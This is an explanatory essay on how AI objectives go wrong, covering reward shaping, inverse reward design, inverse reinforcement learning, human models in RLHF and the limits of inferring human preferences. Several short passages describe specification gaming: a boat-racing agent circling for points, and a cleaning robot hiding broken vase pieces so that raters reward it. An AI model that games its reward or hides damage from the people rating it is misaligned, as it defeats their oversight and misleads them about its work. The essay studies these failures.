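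A proxy can also go wrong by including too much. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses proxies that give a small reward for something that is useful only as a step towards the real goal. Suppose the coffee robot gets a reward of 10 for a delivery and then waits about a hundred moves for the next order, an average of about 0.1 per move. If the designer adds 0.5 for each move spent at the coffee machine, as a hint about where to go, the robot gets the highest average reward by standing there for ever.

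### How experts write reward functions

Designers often give an agent extra rewards as hints about how to reach its goal. This practice, called reward shaping, is meant to speed up learning when the real reward comes rarely. Russell and Norvig's textbook advises against it, recommending that designers measure what people want to achieve, not how they think the agent should behave. Sutton and Barto's standard text on reinforcement learning gives almost the same advice.

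Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, checked whether researchers follow it. They collected 19 papers on reinforcement learning for self-driving cars, mostly from leading conferences and journals, and examined ten in detail, usually with help from the researchers who wrote them. At least 13 of the 19 used reward shaping. Some rewarded the car for staying near the centre of its lane, and one penalised changing lanes, which would discourage the car from giving an erratic pedestrian more room.

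Knox and colleagues then compared a car that drives well but crashes halfway to its destination with one that stays safely parked. Nine of the ten reward functions allowed the comparison, and seven of those nine scored the crash higher. A designer can easily produce this result by accident. If a reward function gives up to 100 points in proportion to the distance covered and takes off 10 for a collision, crashing halfway earns 40 points and staying parked earns none.

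The two functions that passed this test failed a stricter one, which uses the continuity axiom from utility theory to find the crash rate at which driving is worth exactly as much as staying parked. If the designer in the example raises the collision penalty to 60, crashing halfway scores −10, so staying parked is better. But a car that crashes halfway on nine trips out of ten still earns an average of 1 point per trip, which is more than it would earn parked. None of the nine published functions required a car to drive more safely than a legally drunk American driver aged 16 or 17. Under the strictest function, driving would still score higher than staying parked for a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as that driver.

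The figure for drunk teenagers is a rough estimate, and one of the nine functions came from a racing game, where real-world safety standards don't apply. There is also a practical argument for low penalties, since a program that is penalized heavily for every collision may learn never to move. Knox and colleagues answer that designers can start with a small penalty and raise it as the driving improves, as long as they keep this training aid separate from the true objective. None of the eight papers with shaping that they studied closely described this separation.

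It is hard to say what the correct reward function for driving would be. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) avoided this difficulty by giving experts a small task with a known measure of success. The 30 participants, mostly doctoral students, all had experience or advanced training in reinforcement learning. In a one-hour session, each trained a simulated creature on a grid of 16 or 36 squares, with food in one corner and water in another. The creature becomes thirsty at random and cannot eat while thirsty. The aim was to keep it free of hunger for as many of the 200 steps as possible.

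Participants wrote a reward function by choosing only four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. They could have taken a correct answer from the task description: 1 whenever the creature is not hungry, and 0 otherwise. Yet 97 per cent of them shaped their rewards, although the available algorithms could learn without such help. Booth and colleagues then computed the best policy for each submitted function. Of these functions, 83 per cent led to the intended behaviour when food and water were in neighbouring corners, but only 47 per cent did when they were in opposite corners.

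The most common cause was ranking the four conditions from best to worst and assigning numbers to match. One participant's sensible-looking ranking gave 1 for neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 for hungry only, −0.35 for thirsty only and −1 for both. A learning algorithm adds up rewards over time, so the best policy under these numbers is to keep drinking indefinitely. A creature that stays at the water collects 0.3 at nearly every step without the risk of getting thirsty on the way to the food. Of the experts, 83 per cent made remarks that showed this kind of ranking, and 30 per cent mentioned that rewards accumulate.

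Trial and error did not reliably correct the mistakes. Participants tried about four reward functions each. Of the 22 who tried more than one and submitted a function that was valid at least in the easy layout, 15 had earlier tried a function that did much better than the submitted one with at least one of three standard algorithms. In a separate test with 5,196 reward functions, lowering only the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.8 reshuffled their ranking almost completely. A reward function tuned by watching one program learn may therefore fit that program better than it fits the task.

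The study covers one artificial task and gave participants only an hour. The task was otherwise easier than real design work, because participants knew exactly what success meant and had only four numbers to choose. Together with the driving papers, the study gives good support to Russell's second premise, at least for objectives that people write by hand.

### The stated reward as evidence

If designers' reward functions are unreliable, a machine could treat them as clues to what the designers want. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) propose a way to do this in *Inverse Reward Design*. They assume that a designer has particular situations in mind and picks a reward function that produces good behaviour there. Her choice is then evidence of what she wants in those situations, but it may be no guide to what she wants elsewhere.

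In one example, a robot must reach a target. Its designer, Alice, expects it to meet only dirt paths and grass. She writes a reward function that rewards short routes and penalises crossing grass, and she tests it on a map with only these two terrains. Later the robot comes to a field of lava, which Alice never thought of. If the robot takes her function literally, its objective gives it no reason to avoid the lava.

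In the formal version, a reward function is a list of weights, one for each feature of a route, such as the number of grass squares it crosses. Let w* be Alice's true weights, w′ the weights she wrote down, and M the environment she had in mind. Let φ′ be the average features of the routes that a robot would take in M if it followed w′. The probability that Alice writes w′ is then

P(w′ | w*, M) ∝ exp(β w*·φ′),

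where w*·φ′ is the true value of the resulting behaviour and the constant β expresses how good Alice is at choosing reward functions. With a high β, she almost always picks one that works well in M. The robot knows w′ and wants w*, so it reverses the formula with Bayes' rule:

P(w* = w | w′, M) ∝ P(w) exp(β w·φ′) / Z(w).

Here P(w) is the robot's initial belief about the weights, and Z(w) is the sum of the same exponential term over all the reward functions Alice could have written.

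M has no lava, so every route in it crosses zero squares of lava. The weight on lava is therefore multiplied by zero in both the exponential term and Z(w), and affects neither. As a result, the robot learns a good deal about dirt and grass from Alice's function but nothing about lava.

To act under this uncertainty, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' robot samples weights that fit the evidence and chooses the route whose worst score across the sample is highest. If the sampled weights for lava run from +5 to −10, a short cut over two squares of lava could lower the score by 20, so a slightly longer path over dirt is the better choice.

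They tested the method on simulated maps with 5 per cent lava. When the robots had a separate feature for each type of terrain, a robot using the method reliably avoided the lava, while one that took the reward literally often drove into it. In a harder version, the robot had only 50 raw sensor readings and no feature for lava. The method still helped, but it helped less when Alice had defined her reward on the output of a program that sorted every square into dirt, grass or target, because that program could mistake lava for a target.

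This caution would also make the robot avoid an unexpected pot of gold. The method needs a set of candidate reward functions that includes something close to the true one, and it has to solve a planning problem for each alternative it considers. Two follow-ups relax parts of this set-up. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) allows any set of candidates over which the robot can do approximate Bayesian inference. In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018), the designer writes a separate reward function for each training environment and the robot combines them as independent evidence, so she no longer has to find one function that works everywhere.

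Booth and colleagues regard their results as support for inverse reward design, because many experts wrote reward functions that worked in some layouts and failed in others. But some functions failed even in the easy layout, and most experts made the same kind of mistake. Inverse reward design treats a designer's errors as random deviations from a good choice. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and leave biased errors for later work.

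### Incomplete contracts

Economists and lawyers have studied a similar problem for decades. Ideally, a company's contract with a worker would specify the right reward for every action in every circumstance. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, point out that real contracts hardly ever do this, for reasons that also apply to reward functions. Nobody can think of every circumstance, and drafting takes time and money. Some things that matter are impossible to describe or verify, just as a programmer may have no way to compute them. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that faulty reward functions are routine and largely unavoidable, so designers should ask which incomplete objective is best.

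According to contract theory, when only some parts of a job can be measured, it can be better to reward those parts less. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom gave the example of teachers. If a school pays them by their pupils' test scores, they will spend more time on test practice and less on creative problem-solving, which is harder to measure. A fixed salary may produce better teaching. Similarly, a self-driving car that earns a large reward for speed may let other drivers in less often. Its designer may do better to weaken that reward, even though speed is the easiest thing to measure.

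Contracts also work because much of what they require is unwritten. Suppose a firm pays a worker for each box she carries across a room, and a vase is standing in her way. She walks round the vase, even though her contract contains nothing about vases. She knows a court or her employer would hold her responsible for the damage, and other people would think badly of her. Lawyers call such unwritten duties implied terms. A robot whose reward function counts only the boxes it carries will knock the vase over if that is quicker.

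Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield expect that any robust solution will require machines that can consult these outside norms. They don't recommend programming in a fixed list of norms, because the right action depends on the situation. If the boxes contain urgently needed medical equipment, for example, people may not care about the vase, unless it is sacred to the patients. The comparison with employees is limited because a machine brings no interests of its own to the job. But a machine and its designer are still in conflict once the machine's stated reward differs from what the designer wants.

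### Measured outcomes as the objective

Richard Sutton, who proposed the reward hypothesis, and the reinforcement learning researcher David Silver are more optimistic about finding usable objectives. In "Welcome to the Era of Experience" (2025), they propose that machines learn mainly from the measured consequences of their actions, such as exam results or carbon dioxide levels, and less from people's judgements of those actions in advance. For example, a user could say she wants to get fitter. The system would turn that goal into a reward based on her heart rate, sleep and daily steps, and adjust the reward if she was dissatisfied.

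This avoids some of the errors that Knox and Booth found, because it rewards results instead of a designer's ideas about how to get them. It also doesn't require anyone to state the whole objective at the start. But heart rate, sleep and steps are only some of what the user cares about, and an evening run takes time that she might have spent with her family. The theorem on omitted goals applies to measured attributes too. In effect, Silver and Sutton rely on the second of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's remedies, in which people keep revising the proxy. That can work, but only if people notice the losses in time and the machine doesn't stop them from revising it.

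Russell's main example of a faulty objective is the number of clicks, which social media companies can count exactly and train their systems to maximise. He argues that these systems learn to make users more predictable instead of serving their preferences, and suggests that this may be adding to political extremism.

A machine can also score well on a measure without doing the task it is meant to measure. OpenAI trained a program on a boat-racing game and rewarded it for points, and the boat went round in circles hitting the same targets without finishing the race. DeepMind (2020) calls such behaviour specification gaming and attributes it to a fault in the stated task rather than in the learning algorithm. Because the circling boat scored well, someone could find the fault only by comparing its behaviour with what the designers wanted.

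## The assumption that people act on their goals with only random error

A designer who cannot write down an objective or find a measurement to stand in for it can use inverse reinforcement learning, which depends on a model of human behavior. The earliest work assumed that people behave perfectly. Most later work allows for mistakes but assumes that they are random and that serious ones are rare. The usual way of training chatbots on human ratings relies on the same assumption.

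### Rewards that would explain perfect behaviour

Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell derived three algorithms for IRL in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). They assumed that an agent behaved optimally in a Markov decision process with no specified reward function, and worked out which reward functions would make its behaviour optimal.

Suppose a woman chooses each hour whether to spend it in the kitchen or the garden, and always picks the garden. Let Rₖ and R₉ be the rewards for an hour in the kitchen and the garden, and let γ be the discount factor.

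1. If she is in the garden and stays there, her situation is worth V₉ = R₉ + γV₉.
2. If she is in the kitchen and then goes to the garden, it is worth Vₖ = Rₖ + γV₉.
3. Her policy is optimal exactly when the garden is worth at least as much as the kitchen, so V₉ ≥ Vₖ.
4. Subtracting the second equation from the first turns this condition into R₉ ≥ Rₖ.

Ng and Russell proved a general version for any finite number of states. If P₁ holds the transition probabilities under the agent's policy and Pₐ those under some other action, the rewards R must satisfy

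(P₁ − Pₐ)(I − γP₁)⁻¹R ≥ 0

for every other action, where I is the identity matrix. The expression (I − γP₁)⁻¹R lists the values of all the states, like V₉ and Vₖ in the example. The condition therefore requires that no other action lead, on average, to a more valuable state.

A reward of zero everywhere always meets this condition, because every action is then equally good and all behaviour is optimal. In the example, a reward of 5 for both places also fits, and so does 100 for the garden and −3 for the kitchen. Watching the woman for longer would not help, because she would only go to the garden again. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch trace this observation to a 1998 paper by Russell, and note that the ambiguity remains even when the observer has perfect information about optimal behaviour.

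Ng and Russell therefore added criteria for choosing among the rewards that fit. Jordan Alexander describes two of them in The Gradient's *Learning from humans* (2018). The first favours rewards that make the best action beat the next best by as much as possible, with a cap on the rewards so that the difference cannot grow without limit. The second penalises large rewards, which leaves most states at zero and gives a simpler function. Both can be included in a linear program, a type of problem that computers solve efficiently. With a cap of 10, the first criterion gives the garden a reward of 10 and the kitchen −10. The cap determines the size of these numbers, though, and the woman may like the garden only slightly better.

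The third algorithm needs only a sample of the agent's behaviour. It describes the reward as a weighted sum of features, such as a car's average speed, and searches for weights that give the observed behaviour a higher score than every alternative policy found so far. It then computes the best policy for those weights, adds it to the alternatives and repeats the search. Lecture notes from Brown University (2024) call the method impractical but an important first step.

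For some purposes the ambiguity does no harm. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) showed that a machine can perform nearly as well as an expert without recovering the expert's reward function. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, two drivers with the same average feature values earn the same average reward, whatever the weights are. The machine therefore only needs to match the expert's averages, though this means it will also match the expert's bad habits.

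Perfect optimality is a poor assumption about real people. The office worker from the coffee example took the back corridor every time, which implied a spill penalty of at least 24.4. Suppose she now takes the hallway one day in ten, although nothing else has changed. If both choices are optimal, she must be indifferent between them, so her penalty is exactly 24.4. The inferred penalty would be the same if she took the hallway nine days in ten. Ng and Russell listed suboptimal behaviour as an important problem for later research.

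### Boltzmann rationality

The usual remedy is to make better options more probable instead of certain. Under Boltzmann rationality, the probability that a person chooses option c is

P(c) = exp(βU(c)) / Σ exp(βU(c′)),

where U(c) is the option's expected utility and the sum runs over all the options. If there are only two and the better one is worth d more, she picks it with probability 1/(1 + exp(−βd)). The constant β sets how reliably she does so:

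| β | Value gap 0.1 | Value gap 1 | Value gap 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 52% | 73% | 95% |
| 3 | 57% | 95% | 99.99% |

At β = 0 a person chooses at random, and as β grows she comes closer to always choosing the best option. As the table shows, the formula also assumes that she makes fewer mistakes when more is at stake and is never more likely to choose a worse option than a better one.

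Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, derive the formula from the idea of a person who settles for good enough. Suppose we know only that her choices fall short of the best option by ε on average. Many probability distributions fit this description. The principle of maximum entropy selects the most spread-out of them, on the ground that any other would build in information we don't have. So we maximise the entropy, −Σ p(c) ln p(c), while keeping the average utility at its required level and making the probabilities add up to 1. With a multiplier for each of the two constraints, β and μ, the derivative with respect to each p(c) must be zero:

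−ln p(c) − 1 + βU(c) + μ = 0.

Solving for p(c) gives exp(βU(c)) times a constant, which is the Boltzmann formula. A larger shortfall means a smaller β. For example, if two options differ in value by 1, an average shortfall of 0.27 corresponds to β = 1, and an average shortfall of 0.05 corresponds to β = 3.

This derivation justifies the formula for an observer who knows nothing about the person except her average shortfall. Psychologists know much more than that about the mistakes people make.

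Another justification comes from the psychologist Duncan Luce, who proposed in 1959 that the relative odds of choosing two options should not depend on what else is available. The Boltzmann formula has this property, which is not always plausible. If someone likes an apple and a bag of crisps equally, the formula gives each a one-half chance of being chosen. If a second, identical bag is added, the chance of choosing crisps rises to two thirds. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point to random-utility models as an alternative, in which a person always picks the option that seems best, but random disturbances affect how good each one seems.

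The formula uses the office worker's occasional trips through the hallway. If she takes the corridor nine times in ten and β is 1, the corridor must be worth ln 9, or about 2.2, more to her than the hallway, which implies a spill penalty of about 46. At β = 3, the same behaviour implies a penalty of about 32. The modeller can't determine β from the worker's route choices alone, because a careless person with strong preferences can behave identically to a careful person with weaker ones.

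### Choices that follow one another

A demonstration usually consists of many choices, each of which affects later ones. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart et al., 2008) applied the maximum-entropy principle to whole sequences of decisions and used it to model drivers' route preferences. Ziebart then refined this approach into maximum causal entropy IRL, which *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) describes as the most popular form of IRL.

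In this model, the person maximises reward plus a bonus for varying her actions. This makes her suboptimal actions look like random mistakes. For a reward r, her behaviour follows from three equations:

- Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ × the expected V of the next state
- V(s) = ln Σ exp Q(s,a), summed over the actions a
- P(a in s) = exp(Q(s,a) − V(s))

V(s) is a "soft" maximum of the Q values, whereas ordinary planning would use the highest Q. If two actions are worth 1 and 0, the ordinary value is 1 and the soft value is ln(e + 1), or 1.31, which is the sum of an average reward of 0.73 and a bonus of 0.58. For a task with a fixed end, the calculation starts at the last step and works backwards.

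To learn the reward, an algorithm starts with guessed feature weights, computes how a person with those weights would behave if she erred only at random, and compares the average features of that behaviour with those of the demonstrations. If the demonstrations contain more of some feature, the algorithm raises its weight. It repeats this until the averages match. Gleave and Toyer show that, when the reward is a weighted sum of features, this procedure also moves towards the weights that make the demonstrations most probable.

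The word "causal" matters when outcomes depend partly on chance. The 2008 version gives each path a weight that grows exponentially with its reward. If this weight is multiplied by the path's probability, the model can favour a gamble that is worth no more on average than a safe option. For example, a person might choose between a sure 0 and an even chance of winning or losing 3. The winning path gets a weight of 0.5 × e³, or about 10, the losing path gets almost nothing, and the safe path gets 1. The gamble therefore has 91 per cent of the total weight, although both options are worth 0 on average. The causal version gives each option 50 per cent, because it rewards variety only in the person's decisions, not in chance outcomes.

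Allowing for error has two advantages. Every possible demonstration has some probability, so a single slip cannot rule out the true reward function. The pattern of slips also provides information about that function. Cao and colleagues show that if a person's behaviour follows this kind of model exactly, an observer can recover her reward function, up to a constant, by watching her under two different discount factors or in sufficiently different environments.

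### Mistakes that point the same way

Now take a person who wants to stop snacking in the evening but snacks on eight evenings out of ten. Let d be the value of snacking minus the value of not snacking. Boltzmann rationality requires

0.8 = 1/(1 + exp(−βd)), so βd = ln(0.8/0.2) = ln 4.

The fitted value gap in favour of snacking is about 1.39 at β = 1 and 0.46 at β = 3. The model always assigns a higher value to the more frequent choice, so no positive β will reverse the sign, and a machine that acts on this estimate will keep the cupboard full of snacks.

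With more data, the machine assigns a higher probability to the wrong answer. At β = 1, her behaviour over ten such evenings is about 460 times as probable under the fitted gap of 1.39 as under the hypothesis that not snacking is worth 1 more to her. Over twenty evenings, it is more than 200,000 times as probable. The model doesn't allow for a person who fails in the same direction night after night, so it cannot distinguish her from somebody who loves snacks and sometimes forgets to buy them.

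Russell gives the example of a chess player who loses because she made a move that let her opponent force a win. A machine that assumes perfect rationality might conclude that she wanted to lose. A machine that assumes Boltzmann rationality handles a single blunder better, since it can treat the blunder as a slip among many good moves. But if a beginner walks into the same trap in most of her games, this machine would also infer that she likes the result. Russell concludes that machines have to take into account the mental processes by which people actually choose.

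Zhi-Xuan and colleagues make the same objection to noisy rationality in general, citing decades of psychological research on systematic errors. For example, people judge an option differently depending on its wording, and they misjudge very high and very low probabilities. They also use rules of thumb for problems too hard to solve exactly.

The model remains in use partly because it is convenient. It has one parameter and works with large problems. Gleave and Toyer report that methods built on maximum causal entropy have learned rewards from pixels and for simulated robots. Bayesian IRL, which keeps track of every reward function that fits the evidence, had by then worked only in small, simple environments. Random error may also be a fair description of practised behaviour, such as driving a familiar route, but it is least suitable for behaviour that people want to change in themselves.

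### Comparisons and human feedback

People can often tell which of two performances is better even if they could not give a good one themselves. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), raters compare pairs of outputs, a program learns a reward function from their choices, and the system is then trained to score well on it. Developers have used this method to turn language models into assistants.

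The link between ratings and rewards is usually the Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952 for ranking things by paired comparison. The probability that a rater prefers A to B is

P(A over B) = 1/(1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))).

This is Boltzmann rationality with two options and β set to 1. Training adjusts the reward function to make the raters' choices as probable as possible. If they prefer answer A to B in 80 of 100 comparisons, the fitted reward gap is again ln 4, whether every rater was somewhat unsure or 80 firmly preferred A and 20 firmly preferred B. In the second case, the model treats a real disagreement as random error.

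Comparisons can also contain systematic mistakes like the snacker's. If raters regularly mistake a confident tone for accuracy, the reward function will favour confidence, and collecting more ratings will only reinforce this. The same problem arises if raters see only part of what happened. Suppose a cleaning robot breaks a vase and pushes the pieces under the sofa. A rater who sees only the tidy room will prefer this to a run that leaves the pieces in view. Because the formula treats her answer as a judgement of everything the robot did, the learned reward will favour hiding the damage.

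### Whether raters judge by reward or by regret

Even a careful rater who sees everything may not be answering the question that the model assumes. When robots or game-playing programs learn from comparisons, the rater typically watches two short clips. The usual model assumes that she prefers the clip with the higher partial return, the sum of the rewards earned during the clip. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose that people judge instead by regret, which is the value lost by not acting optimally. If nothing in the task depends on chance, the regret of a clip is

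value of the starting state − (rewards during the clip + value of the final state),

where both values assume the best possible behaviour from then on.

Suppose an agent is five moves from its goal and every move costs 1. In one clip it moves two steps towards the goal, and in another it moves two steps away. Both clips have a partial return of −2, so the usual model predicts that raters will split evenly between them. The first clip has a regret of −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0. The second ends seven moves from the goal, so its regret is −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4. If preferences follow regret in the Boltzmann formula, 98 per cent of raters will choose the first clip. In another of Knox and colleagues' examples, a car speeds towards a wall. A clip that stops just before the crash contains no penalty, so it has a higher partial return than a clip of a car that escapes a crash with a scrape.

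Knox and colleagues prove that unlimited comparisons based on regret are enough to recover a reward function with the same optimal policies as the true one. Comparisons based on partial return may not be enough, even if raters behave exactly as the model assumes. In the example above, adding 2 to every reward would change the reward for each move from -1 to 1. The predicted preferences between clips of equal length would stay the same, because both clips would gain the same amount, but an agent that receives 1 per move would avoid the goal forever.

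A second failure arises when raters make no random errors. Suppose an agent can play safe for 0 or take an even chance of winning a prize or losing 10. Raters who judge clips by their outcomes will rank a win above safety and safety above a loss, whether the prize is 9 or 11. Yet the gamble is worth taking only when the prize is 11. A ranking of outcomes doesn't show how strongly raters prefer one outcome to another, as choices between gambles would. Under the Boltzmann model, the raters' error rate provides this information, because they pick the worse clip more often when the gap in value is smaller. Errors with another cause, such as tiredness, will therefore distort the estimated strength of their preferences.

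To see how people judge in practice, Knox and colleagues asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, to compare clips from a delivery game on a grid. Reaching the destination earned 50 points, hitting a sheep lost 50 and ended the game, and each move deducted points depending on the road surface. The regret model predicted the workers' preferences better than partial return did, and the reward functions learned with it led to better behaviour.

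This is good evidence against partial return in a small game without chance events, whose rules the participants had learned. It is weaker evidence that people judge by regret in general. The regret model assumes that a rater can recognise the best action, which is doubtful when the work is beyond her expertise. When luck affects the outcome, she must also judge the decision rather than its result. For example, buying a lottery ticket is still a mistake if the ticket wins. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge either way, depending on their training and how the question is asked. The regret model changes the assumption about what raters care about, but it keeps the Boltzmann formula and so still treats their errors as random.

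*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines what happens when raters judge by regret but the learning program assumes they judge by partial return. The program then learns each action's optimal advantage, which is how far the action falls short of the best one available, and uses it as the reward. In the original environment the mistake can be harmless, because the best actions score 0 and all others score less. But the scores depend on the layout of that environment. If a new road opens, the action that was best may no longer be, and its stored score of 0 would then be wrong.

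### Corrections, commands and the off switch

Jeon, Milli and Dragan extend Boltzmann rationality to almost anything a person does around a robot. They treat her behaviour as a reward-rational choice, which means she picks approximately the best option from a set, given the reward she has in mind. She doesn't have to see the options or think of herself as choosing. To interpret what she does, the designer has to specify the set of options and a "grounding", a rule that matches each option to a robot behaviour. The Boltzmann formula then gives the probability of her choice under each possible reward function.

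| What the person does | Her options | Robot behaviour that each option stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Pushes the robot's arm | every push she could have given | the planned movement, bent smoothly through the new position |
| Switches the robot off | switching it off or doing nothing | stopping where it is or carrying on |
| Gives an instruction | every instruction she might have given | all the paths that obey it, with equal probability |
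| Writes a reward function | every function she could have written | what the robot would do with it in training |

Suppose the office worker turns the coffee robot off while it is in the hallway. Beforehand, the robot thought it equally likely that carrying on was worth 2 more to her than stopping or 5 less. At β = 1, she would press the off switch with a probability of 12 per cent in the first case and 99 per cent in the second. By Bayes' rule, the probability that stopping was better rises from 50 to 89 per cent. The robot can use what it has learned about hallways on its next trip.

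Options that the person passed up also count as evidence. A robot told "Do not go into the water" could obey by standing still, but if the person had wanted that, she would probably have chosen a more fitting instruction. Praise and punishment also need careful interpretation. Jeon and colleagues cite studies in which people rewarded or punished according to how performance compared with their expectations, so a punishment suggests more strongly that the robot fell short of expectations than that its behaviour was bad in itself.

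Because the same formula applies to every kind of feedback, a robot can combine them by multiplying their probabilities, provided they are independent given the reward. It can also work out which kind to ask for next. In Jeon and colleagues' simulations, demonstrations were the most informative at first, and comparisons became more useful once the robot had a rough idea of the reward.

The drawback is that a designer usually has to guess which options the person was choosing from. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) describes a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts in bright packaging because she doesn't notice the cheaper, larger packet beside it. A robot that assumes she saw both will infer that she likes bright packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

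Freedman and colleagues also simulated a person who showed a robot how to cross a grid containing lava. She considered only routes that ended at the goal, all of which were poor. The robot assumed that she had also considered a route that avoided the lava but ended elsewhere, and had rejected it. It therefore badly misjudged her reward function and performed worse than a robot that knew which routes she had considered. The simulated person made no random errors, because she always picked the best route she had thought of.

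## Whether goals can be told apart from mistakes

Every method described so far for learning goals from behaviour relies on a human model that the designer chose, and that model may be wrong. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) proved, in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, that no amount of behaviour is enough on its own for a machine to learn the human model as well, that is, to learn both what a person wants and how she tends to go wrong.

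### Planners and reward functions

Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person by a reward function R, which represents what she wants, and a planner p, which is the process, including its biases, that turns a reward function into behaviour. Applying the planner to the reward function gives her policy π, so p(R) = π. The observer sees π and has to infer p and R from it. To make the task as easy as possible, they assume that the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation, so watching her for longer would give no further information.

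A man who watches videos until one o'clock every night and is tired at work the next day may value the videos more than sleep and be choosing well. Or he may value sleep more but give in each evening to the more immediate pleasure. Two observers who disagree about which is true can still make identical predictions about when he will go to bed.

Armstrong and Mindermann's first theorem is that for any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. This is true because one possible planner outputs that policy whatever reward function it receives. The man's behaviour therefore doesn't rule out any reward function. Even if he wanted only to become a concert pianist, some planner would have him watching videos until one.

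Watching a person in enough different environments can reduce the ambiguity that Ng and Russell found in perfect behaviour. This doesn't work when the planner is unknown, because some planner will fit whatever the person does in each new environment.

A machine meant to help the man might look for a policy that does reasonably well whatever his reward function is. How well this can work is limited, as measured by regret, the value lost by not acting optimally. For every policy, there is some reward function under which its regret is at least half the largest regret that any policy could have under any reward function. Armstrong and Mindermann take this bound from a 2017 result by Tom Everitt and colleagues about machines that receive a corrupted reward signal.

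Suppose the machine can cut off the man's internet connection at eleven or leave it on. If he wants sleep, cutting it off has a value of 1 and leaving it on has a value of −1. If he wants videos, the values are reversed. The wrong choice is 2 worse than the right one. Tossing a coin has an expected value of 0 in both cases, which is 1 below the best, and no other policy guarantees a smaller loss. In general, replacing R with −R changes the sign of every value, so a policy's regret under R and its regret under −R add up to the gap between the best and worst policies under R. At least one of them is therefore at least half that gap.

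The bound describes the worst case and treats absurd reward functions the same as sensible ones. A machine with information about which reward functions are more probable could do much better on average, but it would need some basis for those probabilities.

### Why a preference for simple explanations does not help

Scientists also face many theories that fit the same data, and they usually prefer the simplest, a rule known as Occam's razor. A planner that ignores what the person wants looks contrived, so one might expect the rule to eliminate it. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that it doesn't. They measure the complexity of an object by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, known as its Kolmogorov complexity. The argument has three steps:

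1. A program for any pair (p, R) that fits the behaviour becomes a program for the policy with one short addition, an instruction to apply p to R. So no pair that fits can be much simpler than the policy itself.
2. A few short instructions are enough to build certain absurd pairs out of the policy.
3. Those absurd pairs are therefore almost as simple as the simplest pair that fits.

They construct three such "degenerate" pairs. The first combines the indifferent planner, which outputs π whatever reward it is given, with a reward of zero for everything. The second combines a greedy planner, which always takes the action with the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for doing what π prescribes and 0 for anything else. The third combines an anti-greedy planner, which always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, with a reward of −1 for doing what π prescribes and 0 for anything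 else.

One can build a reversed pair from any explanation, including the one most people would accept. The negative of a planner p is defined by −p(R) = p(−R) for any reward function R. If p(R) is the observed behaviour π, then −p(−R) = p(R) = π, so the negative planner with the negative reward function fits the behaviour exactly as well as the original pair, and describing it takes only two more minus signs.

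Suppose that the man in fact wants sleep, a job and regular meals, and that he plans sensibly except for a weakness for immediate pleasure late at night. The five explanations of his behaviour then look like this:

| Explanation | What he wants | How he chooses | What a machine would do for him |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasonable | sleep, his job, his meals | sensibly, except late at night | help him get to bed |
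| Indifferent | nothing | by a fixed routine that no wish could change | nothing in particular |
| Greedy | to do exactly what he does | perfectly | keep the videos playing |
| Anti-greedy | to do anything other than what he does | as badly as possible | make him do something else, all day long |
| Reversed | to be exhausted, jobless and hungry | against his own wishes, except late at night | get him dismissed |

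All five predict the same behaviour, so testing their predictions cannot tell them apart. The essay *preferences as an instinctive stance* contrasts this use of preferences with the philosopher Daniel Dennett's. Dennett treats people as having beliefs and goals in order to predict what they will do, whereas a machine meant to help people has to identify their preferences in order to satisfy them.

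The standard human model also has a reversed pair, because changing the sign of both β and the utilities in the Boltzmann formula leaves every probability unchanged. A person with β = 3 who likes sleep behaves exactly like a person with β = −3 who hates it. Researchers assume that β is positive, but the behaviour does not confirm this.

### How firm the simplicity argument is

The length of a program depends on the programming language, and Armstrong and Mindermann concede that their conclusion is false in some languages. For example, someone could invent a language in which the single symbol 0 stands for the reasonable explanation and every other pair needs an enormous program. They therefore limit the claim to languages that can express operations such as "take the best action" or "reverse the sign" briefly, as ordinary languages can. Computer scientists have no agreed definition of a reasonable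 language. But anyone designing a language to make the right answer short would need to know it first.

A related weakness is that Armstrong and Mindermann treat two pairs as equally simple if their lengths differ by less than some small constant. In the usual way of turning simplicity into probability, each extra bit of program halves an explanation's probability, so a difference of ten bits makes one explanation about a thousand times as probable as another. A simplicity rule could therefore strongly favour either the reasonable pair or its reverse, depending on which is a few bits shorter in the chosen programming language, and this makes it a poor basis for deciding whether a man wants to sleep.

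Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture, with evidence but no proof, that the reasonable explanation is much more complex than the degenerate ones. One piece of evidence is how much detail a full account of human bias needs. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected what they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A reasonable planner has to include the size of every such effect.

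They also argue that the behaviour doesn't contain this detail, because people disagree about which behaviour is irrational. American and Indian participants in a 1984 study gave systematically different explanations of the same acts. In a 1974 study by Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky, people disagreed about the rational answer to a puzzle about gambles, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for the other side. A description of the man's "mistakes" would therefore depend partly on who was judging him.

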